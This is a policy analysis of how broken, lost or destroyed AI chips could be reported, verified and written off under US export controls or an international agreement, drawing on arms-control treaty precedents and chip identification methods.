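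Whether a broken chip is worth repairing depends partly on how the repair price compares with the price of a working replacement. If a repair costs 10 percent of the chip's original price, fixing a V100 would cost about $1,000, while a replacement costs $60. Repairing a 40-gigabyte A100 would cost about $1,200, compared with $1,900 for a used one. An H100 cost roughly $32,000 new in 2024, so repairing it would cost about $3,200, while used ones sell for around $18,500. An owner outside China could therefore sensibly scrap a V100 but repair an H100 with the same fault.

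Export controls change that calculation. A buyer who cannot legally get a new H100 will probably pay more for a working one, which makes more difficult repairs worth paying for. An American operator may decide in good faith that a chip is not worth fixing and sell it cheaply for parts to a workshop in Shenzhen that may find it worth repairing. New START allowed a weapon to be written off because of "considerable financial costs". A similar test for AI chips, based on the owner's costs, would allow owners to write off exactly the chips that buyers under an export ban would want.

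### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check that advanced AI chips sent abroad have not gone to a forbidden country. It was still not law in early December 2026. In November, senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

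On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for that package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The final text was not yet public on 4 December, so the clauses below may change.

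An early version of the bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require licensed exporters to report promptly once they had "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had been diverted to another user, or had been subject to tampering or attempted tampering. Breakdown is not on the list, so an exporter would have nothing to report under these headings if a chip burned out in its approved data centre. If the owner sent the same chip to a repair shop in another city, the exporter might have to report it as being in the wrong place.

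*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which a Michigan congressman offered for the House defence bill, contains a longer version from June 2026. It has no clause on chips that are lost, damaged or beyond repair. It mentions disposal once, in defining one of the methods an exporter might use to show that its chips are where they should be. The Commerce Department would choose among these methods, and its choice could vary by region and by company. Each method would treat a broken chip differently.

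One method is a periodic audit or inventory at the data centre. An auditor would presumably notice that a listed chip was missing, but the amendment does not specify what evidence would explain its absence. It also does not require surprise visits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises similar wording in the version that a House committee passed in March for the same omission. An owner with advance notice could move incriminating items or prepare a repair story for each missing chip.

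Another method is for a trusted company to state periodically that all its chips are "accounted for". An American company using this method must certify that it keeps "continuous and sufficiently secure control, operation, repair" and disposal of the chips. This is the nearest the amendment comes to a write-off rule, but it leaves the important terms undefined. A company might treat a dead chip as accounted for if it has the chip itself in a locked cupboard, a recycler's certificate, or only a spreadsheet entry.

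The wording on repair is also unclear. It covers repair "to the extent" that the company does the work or directly supervises it. That could mean that only such repairs are acceptable, or that the company certifies nothing about work done elsewhere. Under the second reading, a chip sent back under warranty might fall outside the promise until it returned.

The third method is a location signal, or ping, that a chip exchanges with a trusted server. A dead chip cannot respond. If a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, the Commerce Department could require a report after allowing "reasonable time" to verify or repair the checking mechanism. A dead chip would then trigger a report, just as a stolen one would. But the amendment does not require the owner to produce the chip, explain the fault or destroy the remains, so officials reading the reports might not be able to tell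 a dead chip from a stolen one.

Newsroom America reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Act, that the company could implement the Act's tracking measures, which its industry association had called "potentially infeasible". Even a fully reliable tracking signal would show only where working chips are, not broken ones.

The amendment would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the "location and current end-user" of each exported chip. That would be the start of a chip registry, but the amendment sets no rule for marking a chip as broken or removing it from the record. START's parties dealt with a similar problem by marking broken missiles with an asterisk. Without a similar rule, an honest owner's broken chips could stay on the record indefinitely, or officials could delete them on the owner's word.

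A false statement could still lead to penalties, because breaching the section would count as a violation of US export control law. But the requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. An American data centre could sell a faulty H100 to a domestic dealer without reporting it under these provisions. If a smuggler then shipped the chip to a workshop abroad, officials might have no record that it had broken or been sold.

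## A reporting and write-off procedure for broken AI chips

The drafts of the Chip Security Act contain no rule for writing off a broken chip. The four treaties have several for missiles, aircraft and tanks, but negotiators wrote them for large, government-owned objects that rarely had accidents.

### How chips differ from missiles and tanks

| Feature of chips | What the treaties relied on | Effect on the treaty rules |
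|---|---|---|
| **Small** | A hidden weapon needs a shelter, a crew or a runway | Breaks the assumption, because anyone can hide a "lost" chip |
| **Numerous** | Officials can look at each accident separately | Breaks it; chips need batches and samples |
| **Invisible to satellites** | Remains can lie in the open for 60 or 90 days | Breaks it; seals, cameras and visits have to replace satellites |
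| **Often privately owned** | A state reports on its own property | Weakens it, because the state must first get the facts from companies |
| **Fail routinely** | A run of accidents looks suspicious | Weakens it, because false claims blend in with true ones |
| **Carry identifiers** | One item matches one entry | Strengthens it, if nobody can move the identifier |
| **Sit in a few large sites** | Inspectors know where to look | Strengthens it |

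Routine failure is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the treaty rules to chips, because false claims would be hard to notice among real failures. Twenty bomber crashes in a year would have alarmed the other side under START. If around one percent of GPUs fail permanently each year, an operator with 100,000 of them would expect about 1,000 failures, and twenty false claims would add only 2 percent to that total.

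*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) argues that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites a tenth of that size. Most chips at such sites would therefore break in places that inspectors already know about, which would help in accounting for them.

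A chip's small size also has one advantage for inspectors, because the owner can post a dead GPU to an examination centre without letting anyone from outside into the server hall. Under INF and START, teams had to travel to the missile and stay for weeks.

The entries would have to start at the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes a registry that follows each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction, and says this is practical partly because fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggested adding a physical identifier to each chip during production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that makers produce millions of these chips a year, mostly for civilian use, so the tracking would have to be automated.

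Chips already in use would need a census. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes basing it on chip makers' records and any government registries. The census should include dead chips. Otherwise an owner could leave out working chips by calling them broken just before the census, and would never have to account for them.

### The closest existing proposal

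The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires that broken, defective and surplus chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until a technical body set up by the agreement arranges to certify their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, and they may not salvage or resell parts unless the technical body expressly allows it. This is close to START's rule for disabled missiles.

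The paragraph leaves the details to an annex that nobody has written yet, and it does not cover chips that go missing. The eight-step procedure below is original and based on the treaty rules, except for the points credited to a named proposal. In it, "the registrar" means the body that runs the chip registry.

1. The holder reports the fault.
2. The holder seals the unit and stores it.
3. The holder classifies the unit as lost, wrecked, repairable or retired.
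4. The holder produces the unit for inspection.
5. An examiner checks it.
6. Someone repairs it, returns it to its maker or destroys it.
7. The registrar closes the entry.
8. The registrar permits a replacement.

The "unit" should be the sealed package containing the processor and its memory, rather than the server or the board. A workshop can move a package to a new board, and a server usually keeps working after a GPU in it fails.

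### Reporting the fault

The duty to report would begin when a technician takes a GPU out of service and removes it from its server. This is better than requiring a report for every fault, which would overwhelm the registrar. At the rates in Meta's two published training jobs, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have between 10,000 and 17,000 interruptions a year, or roughly 27 to 47 a day, and many of them would end with a restart.

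Under START, the party possessing an item had to report an accident involving it. The same rule would settle who reports when several companies run a cluster together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes that if a chip is diverted, the latest holder in its chain of custody is responsible. Each company would then have a reason to record when it handed a chip on.

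INF required notice of an accident within 48 hours, START within five days and CFE within seven. A short deadline matters most when evidence can disappear, as it does after a theft or a fire, and much less for a dead GPU in a sealed bag, which will look the same in three weeks. A sensible rule would require notice within 48 hours when the holder no longer has the chip, and a monthly report for all other cases. With 1,000 permanent failures a year, each monthly report would list about 83 dead chips, plus the ones that turn out to be repairable. The holder would have to report each chip before sending it off site.

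Longer intervals have precedents too. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires an updated register every 90 days. Under American rules from 2024, approved data centres had to file, twice a year, an inventory of the chips they had received, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). But a chip that left the day after an inventory could be gone for almost six months before the next one.

Operators run their data centres with little slack, and they would object to a form for each failed part as pointless paperwork. But they already open a repair ticket for each failed GPU, and software could copy most of the report from it. If sealing, photographing and recording a unit took an hour, a site with 1,000 failed GPUs a year would need about half of one employee's time. The burden would be heavier for a university with a few old servers and no compliance staff, so a registrar might offer small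 holders a free collection service.

#### Would remote checks be enough?

Supporters of location checks could argue that this procedure is unnecessary because a broken chip cannot train a model, so the government needs to know only where the working ones are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that prototypes work on Nvidia chips and that chips already transmit a lot of data about their temperature and power use. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that a chip's built-in security module could confirm its location without revealing the owner's data. Remote checks would also cost far less than inspections.

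This argument is persuasive for chips that respond to remote checks, but a chip falsely reported as lost would not respond, and a working chip on a disconnected network looks the same remotely as a dead one. The argument would be much stronger if chips stopped working unless they regularly received permission to continue, because a hidden chip would then be useless. Most chips already in use lack the hardware for this. Scher and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 estimate, expect a version that could resist a capable state to take two to five years to develop. Until then, remote checks could reduce the number of chips that need a physical explanation, but any chip that doesn't respond would still need one.

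### Sealing and holding the unit

The treaties had few rules for the period between an accident and an inspection. Where they required owners to keep the remains visible, satellites could monitor them.

The holder could seal each failed chip in a numbered, tamper-evident bag on the day it is removed and lock it in a cage monitored by a camera. This would make it harder to swap a good chip for a bad one later, or to strip the failed chip for parts before anyone had seen it. Chips in storage are also easy to recognise as idle because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes, AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run.

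The cage could be at the owner's site or at a depot run by the registrar. A depot is more secure, but units could go missing during shipment. At a large site, a cage that inspectors can visit without warning is probably good enough. For a holder with a handful of chips, a depot makes more sense.

The hold should have a time limit, because manufacturers want faulty units back quickly and operators want to clear their shelves. A period of 60 days from the monthly report would match New START's display period. If nobody asked to see a unit in that time, the holder could destroy it under supervision. A chip returned under warranty could leave earlier, since it would go to another registered holder and its entry would stay open.

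The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer of AI chips. Applying this rule to each warranty return separately would slow repairs considerably. The registrar could instead give standing approval for returns to listed repairers and check that the same units arrived.

### Classifying the unit

| Class | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost** | The holder cannot produce the chip | Investigation; the entry stays open |
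| **Wrecked** | The holder has the chip and does not intend to repair it | Supervised destruction |
| **Repairable** | The holder or maker intends to repair it | The entry stays open, with a mark |
| **Retired** | The chip works but the holder no longer wants it | Sale to a registered holder or supervised destruction |

START left this judgment to the owner, but INF's canister rule required proof that satisfied the other party. An outside finding seems safer for chips, since the owner gains from exaggerating the damage and has all the information. *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation by Gamers Nexus, found repair shops in China that salvage working silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs and modify it by hand. A board that an American operator considers scrap may therefore still hold a working processor.

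But an outside finding for every chip would be slow and expensive, and a rule like START's would avoid most of them. If the owner must destroy, under supervision, every chip it calls wrecked, the owner's judgment is enough because nobody has to decide whether the chip could have been repaired. An outside finding is needed when the owner wants credit for a dead chip but also wants to keep it, perhaps for failure analysis or a museum.

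A chip procedure should also reverse START's incentive to call a wreck "lost", by setting the strictest requirements for the "lost" class. If the holder does not classify a chip by a deadline, the procedure should treat it as repairable, so that delay never removes a chip from the count.

### Producing and examining it

The CFE treaty requires owners to present a whole weapon. For a GPU, the same rule would mean presenting the package with its processor and every memory stack still in place. The holder could keep the cooling plates, the power components and the rest of the server.

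Requiring owners to produce equipment for inspection can fail if they substitute replicas. In a recent criminal case, prosecutors allege that smugglers sent servers to China, then filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas and showed them to the server maker's auditors (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Before an inspection by the Commerce Department, two of them allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. The maker's own team had counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). One defendant agreed to plead guilty in November 2026, another has pleaded not guilty, and a third is at large.

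A broken chip is easier to fake than a working one because an inspector can't expose the fake by switching it on. The examiner therefore has to identify the chip before checking whether it works, using an identifier that is harder to move to another chip than a sticker. START inspectors also read a missile's identifier before anyone cut the missile.

Inspectors need not examine every broken chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes random audits of a chip register, because a data centre for frontier training needs so many chips that random checks would probably catch diversion. The registrar should choose the sample only after the holder has sealed and reported the batch. Holders would then have less control over what inspectors see than weapon owners had under New START.

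#### Manufacturers as examiners

The manufacturer is the obvious examiner. It has the test equipment and factory records, already sees many faulty units under warranty, and can recognise a counterfeit. Nvidia has also done some policing. After pressure from Washington, it reportedly sent field inspectors to some customers and telephoned others to check that their businesses were genuine (Morales, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, 2026).

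Manufacturers also have their own interests, since a maker sells a new chip for each one it helps to write off and may not want to offend a large customer. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials have identified gaps in Nvidia's checks on smuggling. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal server exports, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*). The indictment does not prove guilt, and one manager's alleged conduct is weak evidence about the company, but the case shows why a registrar should not depend on a single firm's staff.

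A manufacturer's interests can hurt honest owners as well. Liu (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly denies RTX 5090 warranty over faded serial number* that a customer said Nvidia refused a warranty claim on a gaming card because its printed serial number was unreadable, and that others described similar refusals. If a registrar applied the same rule, a worn label could stop an owner from writing off a genuine dead chip.

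Dividing the work between the manufacturer and an independent inspector would keep most of the advantages. The manufacturer would supply the test method and perhaps run the test, and the inspector would pick the units, check the seals, watch the test and sign the report.

#### Commercial and military secrets

Owners have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Inspectors could estimate from the number of dead GPUs how many an operator has and how hard it runs them. In a server hall, they could also learn about its network design or cooling. A military operator may not want to reveal that a site exists, and a chip maker may fear that a rival will learn its failure rates.

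These problems were harder for missiles, and the treaties worked around them. Under START, missile owners removed warheads and guidance electronics before inspectors arrived. A GPU's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a dead GPU usually holds much less of its owner's data than a dead hard drive does. The holder could remove any other storage and then hand over the unit at a loading dock or a neutral examination centre. The registrar could publish only regional totals, and outsiders would still learn more than they did from START's accident reports, which were secret.

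Secret military sites are the most difficult case. A state that will not admit a site exists cannot present a dead chip from it without raising questions. The rules could let the state present such chips through a central military depot, with no record of where each one had been installed. The other side would still see the chip, but it could not compare the fault with the site's records.

### Repair, return or destruction

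A repairable chip should stay in the registry with a mark, like START's asterisk for broken missiles. Only listed repairers could receive it, and if they moved the chip package to a different board, the registry entry would stay with the package. If a repair took more than, say, a year, the registrar could ask to see the chip. Otherwise a holder could list a working chip as "under repair" indefinitely.

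If an operator returned a chip to the manufacturer, the chip's entry would then name the manufacturer as the holder. The manufacturer would have to repair the chip, send it to another customer, or destroy it under the same rules as anyone else. The operator would get a free replacement with a new identifier and entry.

CFE's destruction rules specified the damage rather than the tools, requiring that reductions "preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes". Any party could also propose a new procedure, in the same format as the old ones, for a joint body to approve. This approach suits chips well because package designs change every few years, and a method that ruins one generation may leave useful memory intact in the next. The draft by Scher and colleagues similarly relies on approved methods and requires a destruction certificate.

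They are stricter about salvage than the treaties are. A ban on all salvage is simple to enforce, but it would waste power components and metal that pose no danger. A rule closer to CFE's would ban salvage from the sealed package and allow it from everything else. Gamers Nexus's findings support drawing the line there.

An outsider could supervise the shredding at the owner's site or at a central plant. New START's visits after the event would not suit chips, because shredding leaves little to examine. The outsider should be present for the shredding, or at least have confirmed the chips' identities just before it. A mobile shredder that visits a large site monthly could shred about 83 units in one session.

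### Closing the entry and permitting a replacement

A broken chip could stop counting toward its owner's total when the owner reports the damage, as under New START, or when the owner destroys the remains, as under START. Scher and colleagues use the START rule.

Operators would probably prefer to stop counting a chip on the day it fails, because a dead chip produces nothing and counting it takes up a place that a working one could fill. But if chips are counted until they are destroyed, the registrar never has to recover one that it has already crossed off, and the lost capacity is small. If a site with 100,000 GPUs has 1,000 permanent failures a year, and each takes 60 days to go through the procedure, about 164 dead chips are on the count at any time (1,000 × 60 ÷ 365), or 0.16 percent of the site's capacity. Even at 120 days, it would be only 0.33 percent.

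Delay matters more when a job needs a full set of machines, as training on the Lablup cluster did. New START's two limits, one for deployed systems and a higher one for all systems, offer a solution. A site could be allowed to install 100,000 chips and possess 100,500. When a GPU failed, the operator could install a spare the same day, and the broken unit would count as one of the extra 500 until it was destroyed.

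At 1,000 failures a year, those 500 places would last about six months if the operator destroyed nothing. If it destroyed each chip within the normal 60 days, it would use about a third of them. The limit would therefore give the operator a reason to clear its backlog even without the threat of a fine. A cheating operator could hide working chips among the supposedly dead ones, but no more than 500 at a time, and each would be in a sealed bag that an inspector might choose to check.

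Export controls have no such limit on a data centre's total, so a write-off would not automatically make room for another chip. Before approving a replacement, the registrar would instead check that the buyer had not sold the original chip. It could allow one replacement for each sealed and reported chip and withhold approval for any chip the buyer could not present.

After closing an entry, the registrar should keep the chip's identifier and destruction certificate permanently, so that customs officers and later inspectors can check any chip they find against the list.

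### Chips lost without remains

The steps above require a chip to examine. A holder who reports a theft or a shipping accident has no chip to seal or destroy, so the claim needs different evidence.

| Cause | What may exist | What the holder should provide | When doubts can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire** | Burnt boards | Site access, debris, the fire investigator's report | When the debris matches the missing units |
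| **Theft** | A working chip in someone else's hands | Police report, access logs, camera footage | When someone finds the chip |
| **Shipping loss** | A container on the seabed, or nothing | Carrier's records, cargo weights, insurer's report | When the carrier's account survives checks |
| **War** | Ruins that nobody can safely visit | Satellite images, then a site visit | When inspectors can enter |

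A fire rarely belongs in this group, because silicon melts at about 1,400°C, hotter than most building fires, and a burnt server hall should still contain the remains of its chips. The procedure could combine INF's 48-hour notice and right to visit with a new duty to leave the debris in place for a fixed time, such as 14 days, which INF did not require. Chips that inspectors could match to the debris would count as wrecked, and the rest would count as lost, however severe the fire.

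Chip theft resembles the capture of tanks around Nagorno-Karabakh, though it has no real parallel among nuclear missiles. When a chip or tank is taken, the original holder has one fewer, but the total number in the world is unchanged. The registrar should therefore record a stolen chip as missing and presumed working, never as destroyed.

Police and insurance records can help verify a reported theft, but both have limits. A police report may prove only that someone reported the theft. An insurer will often investigate more thoroughly because its own money is at stake, but insurance also makes a false claim more profitable, since an owner who sold an H100 on the black market and then claimed for it could be paid twice. An insurer's refusal to pay is therefore a strong warning sign, but a payout only modestly supports the owner's account.

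A chip registry could reasonably follow CFE's schedule for evidence, which makes documents due within 90 days and doesn't allow a write-off to be completed while ambiguities remain. The registry should also specify who resolves an ambiguity and by when, which CFE left open. The registrar might have 90 days after receiving the documents to ask the holder specific questions, and either side could appeal to an independent panel if they disagreed. If the registrar asked no questions, the holder could replace the chip, but the old chip's entry would stay open and list the cause of loss.

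A serious objection is that this arrangement will sometimes punish honest owners. A company that loses a container in a storm has done nothing wrong but may be unable to prove it. While it waits, its competitors keep working, and a small firm might not survive the delay. Legitimate owners may also hesitate to report a theft if doing so stops them from buying chips.

If the registrar believed every such owner, it would also reward every liar, so some unfairness is hard to avoid, but several measures could limit the harm. An open entry should carry no fine, and should mean only that the registrar does not know where the chip is, not that it suspects the owner. A loss allowance could let each owner replace a small number of missing chips immediately. Deadlines could be less strict than CFE's, so that an owner who reported late would face a longer investigation instead of losing all credit. Owners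 could also insure against both the delay and the loss.

In a war, the registrar may have to wait years for an inspection. Satellite images can show that a data centre has burned, but not whether lorries removed its servers the week before. The entries for its chips should stay open until inspectors can visit. In the meantime, the owner's government could allow replacements for essential services.

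### When a written-off chip reappears

A missing chip may turn up in a returned shipment, a second-hand shop or a customs shed. Malaysian customs found $12 million worth of AI chips inside 30 servers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. With a shared registry, officers could check the identifiers of seized chips against lists of those reported lost, stolen or destroyed.

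They should first confirm the chip's identity, because smugglers can copy a serial number from a dead chip onto a live one. An owner who had honestly destroyed the original would then look guilty. If the identity is genuine, the consequences depend on the entry.

A holder who finds a lost chip and reports it within 48 hours should face no penalty. The registrar would reopen the chip's entry. If the holder had already received a replacement, it would have to surrender one of the two chips or fit both within its limit. Under a similar START rule, a country that took a weapon off static display had to eliminate it.

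If a stolen chip turns up in someone else's possession, the registrar should trace who has held it since the theft as well as who originally owned it. One such case proves little about the original owner, but a dozen chips stolen from the same owner and sold through the same dealer would justify re-examining the owner's other claims.

The most serious discovery is a working chip that has a destruction certificate, because either the certificate is false or someone swapped in another chip before the shredding. The registrar should re-examine every certificate from the same inspector, site and batch, and suspend replacements until it has an explanation. The owner may be innocent if a contractor kept the chip, so the owner should be allowed to use its seals and handover records as a defense.

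Insiders may expose more false claims than customs officers. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). A technician who sealed a working GPU in a bag marked "dead", for example, could be a valuable witness.

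### A treaty between states and a licence held by a company

The eight steps would work differently under a treaty than under an export licence. With a licence, one government sets the terms and the company must accept them to get its chips. The United States could require a write-off procedure as a licence condition without negotiating with anyone. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule of November 2026 already requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States whose suppliers meet reporting requirements.

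Some of the rule's duties also apply after the original sale. A data centre that begins to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies after receiving its chips needs a licence, even if it was not a party to that sale (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A write-off duty could likewise remain in force through each resale and repair of a chip.

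A licence has limits that a treaty might not. American officials generally need the host country's cooperation to inspect a warehouse abroad. The licence also doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States, which China would have no right to check. A treaty could cover both countries' chips and give each the right to examine the other's, while companies continued to own them. The draft by Scher and colleagues takes this approach and would let large data centres stay where they are.

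A company that breaks its licence usually wants money, and the government can use its police, courts and the threat of refusing future chips against it. Under a treaty, the state itself might order the false loss claim. Its police could write the theft report, its fire service could describe a fire that never happened, and a state-owned insurer could pay the claim. Records that are useful against a company may be almost worthless against its government, so a treaty should depend much more on physical remains and on visits by the other side.

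Choosing an examiner would also be harder. The Commerce Department could appoint Nvidia and supervise its work, but China would be unlikely to accept an American company's word about a broken chip in Texas. Each side would want its own inspectors present, or a joint technical body whose staff both sides trusted. If they disagreed, neither could revoke the other's licence. The November rule allows the United States to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. But treaty partners would need an agreed way to settle a dispute over a few missing chips before either used such measures.

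## Confirming a chip's identity, its fault and its destruction

Before the registrar closes an entry, an examiner has to confirm that the chip is the registered one, that its condition matches the owner's report, and that nobody can use it again. Inspectors could do much of this for a missile by measuring it and watching it burn. A dead chip usually looks the same as a working one, and most of the reliable ways to identify a chip require it to be running.

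### Is this the registered chip?

The serial number on the board is the easiest identifier to check. Nvidia prints it on a sticker with a bar code, according to its *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (2023), so an examiner can scan it in seconds without powering the board. But the sticker identifies only the board, so if a workshop moves the chip package to another board, the serial number doesn't move with it. The smuggling case in which defendants allegedly moved stickers with a hair dryer suggests that a sticker is weak evidence even of the board's identity.

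Software can also read identifiers from a running GPU. Nvidia's documentation for nvidia-smi, its management tool, lists a serial number that matches the printed one, a UUID that matches no physical label, and a separate 64-bit device identifier. An examiner could catch a swapped sticker by comparing the printed and electronic serial numbers. Catching a swapped processor requires a number stored in the processor, so the maker would have to tell the registrar where the hardware stores each number. The registry could then record the board and processor numbers as a pair when the chip leaves the factory. Examiners should read these numbers on the registrar's own test machine, because an owner could alter the software on its server to report false numbers.

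#### Signed reports from a key inside the chip

A cryptographic key gives stronger evidence, because a chip can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this process, called attestation, works on Nvidia's H100. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses in the processor. A later identity check has five steps:

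1. The GPU's security processors start up, and signature checks confirm that their software is genuine.
2. The GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, and uses the original key to certify it.
3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU up to Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
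4. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings with the second key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the report with values that Nvidia has published.

Because the key is in the processor, this proof of identity would still work if the processor were moved to another board. For each check, the examiner should send the GPU a new random number to sign, so that nobody can pass by replaying an old report.

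An owner with a laboratory might be able to copy the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that someone with physical access could potentially extract it with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern GPU package carries a high risk of ruining the silicon. That risk would deter some false loss claims, since the owner would have to endanger the chip it was trying to keep.

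The key may also be in a different component. In Nvidia's GB200 switch systems, some components have their identity key in an external security chip, according to Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*. A signature made with that key identifies the security chip, which someone could move to other hardware. The registrar would need to know where the key is in each product.

A GPU has to start before it can sign a report, which is the biggest limitation for write-offs. A GPU with a few bad memory rows can probably still sign one, but one with a dead processor cannot.

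#### Physical fingerprints

No two chips are physically identical, even if they share a design. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a component that turns small manufacturing differences into an identifier. But temperature, supply voltage and ageing can change some of the identifier's bits, according to *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026). This is a particular problem for write-offs, because the chips are often old and always faulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the security and feasibility of using PUFs to identify AI chips need more research.

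Tee and Happel found a way to fingerprint existing GPUs with software alone. Their program makes different parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it, which varies from one GPU to another. They tested 24 H200s in 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs did so 100 percent of the time.

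The perfect score has a 95 percent confidence interval that extends down to 98.5 percent, which would mean 15 errors per 1,000 chips. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after transport, a change in temperature or years of use. The method depends on recording each chip's fingerprint in advance, ideally before sale, so chips already in use would have to be fingerprinted while they still worked.

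Other measurements are better at identifying a GPU's model than an individual chip. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different areas of memory. The resulting map of an RTX 5090 barely changed during six hours at full load and was easy to distinguish from an RTX PRO 6000's. But those are different products, so the result does not show that the method can tell two RTX 5090s apart. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that tiny rounding differences in calculations also reveal a GPU's model but not which unit it is. A model check could still expose a cheap GPU labelled as an expensive one.

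Damage can make a chip harder to identify by its fingerprint. Alpay and Alpay treat missing processor units or a poor match with the first map as signs of a failed measurement. A faulty GPU could produce either sign, and the result would look much the same to an examiner as if the owner had presented a different chip.

A fingerprint read with light may avoid this problem. *Enhancing Co-packaging Optics Enabled Silicon Photonics Security Assurance Hardware Fingerprinting* (2026) describes tiny patterns that manufacturers can build into unused areas of photonic chips, which process light. Each pattern reflects a distinctive mix of wavelengths, and an examiner could probably read it without running the chip. The experiments used photonic test structures, so the technique would still need testing on GPUs, where the package might block the light.

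| Identifier | What it identifies | Works without power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Printed serial number** | Board | Yes | Someone can move or copy the sticker |
| **Electronic serial number** | Board | No | Stays with the board if the processor moves |
| **Signed report** | Whichever component holds the key | No | The security processors must start |
| **Counter-race fingerprint** | Individual GPU | No | Tested on only 24 GPUs |
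| **Memory-timing map** | At least the model | No | Not shown to separate GPUs of the same model |
| **Optical pattern** | Chip or design, depending on how the maker varies it | Probably | Not yet shown on GPUs |

#### Identifying a chip that will not start

For a completely dead chip, the best electronic evidence comes from before it failed. The operator's monitoring software could request a signed report from each GPU once a day and store it with the board's serial number. When a GPU failed, the registrar would already have proof, at most a day old, of which processor was on that board. The seal on the bag would cover the time from removal to examination, leaving a gap of up to a day plus the time a technician took to remove the GPU.

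The manufacturer could also engrave a number on every package and photograph it at the factory. An engraving is harder to move than a sticker, although a skilled forger could copy it. If only the board has failed, the manufacturer may be able to power up the processor on test equipment long enough to get a signed report.

The registry also makes substitution harder. Suppose an owner keeps a working H100 and presents a dead one in its place. If the dead chip is also registered, someone will eventually have to account for it, and its remains will already be gone. The fraud works best with a dead chip that was never registered, such as a factory reject or one that failed before the registry began. Manufacturers should therefore have to register or destroy their rejects. Examiners would still need to check that the package was genuine, because complete registration would not stop counterfeits.

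Some honest owners will still have a dead chip with no readable identity. The registrar could accept it for destruction and record it as unidentified remains of its model. The original entry would stay open or count against the owner's loss allowance, but the owner would get some credit for handing over a real chip.

### Is it really beyond repair?

A diagnosis matters mainly when an owner wants to keep a dead chip instead of having it destroyed, or when the registrar suspects a company of reporting working chips as broken. It also shows which failures are genuine, and the registrar needs that information to set a loss allowance.

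The examiner can begin with software. When a GPU has a fault, Nvidia's nvidia-smi tool displays a recommended recovery action, such as a reset or a reboot. None of the five possible recommendations means that the GPU is permanently broken, and Nvidia warns that they are not meant to identify the underlying fault. An examiner could therefore use the recommendations to find chips that may need only a restart, but not to prove that a chip is permanently broken.

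A GPU board also has a small permanent memory that stores settings and records, including how long the GPU's driver has run. If an owner claims a chip wore out after three years of constant use but the board has recorded only a few weeks, the examiner should ask why. The records cover the board, though, so they may be of little use in judging a processor that was moved from another board.

#### Dead boards and dead processors

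An operator may see the same error whether the processor itself or a power component on the board has failed. If only the power component has failed, the processor still works and a repair shop could salvage it.

Telling the two apart usually takes physical tests, beginning with those that leave the unit intact.

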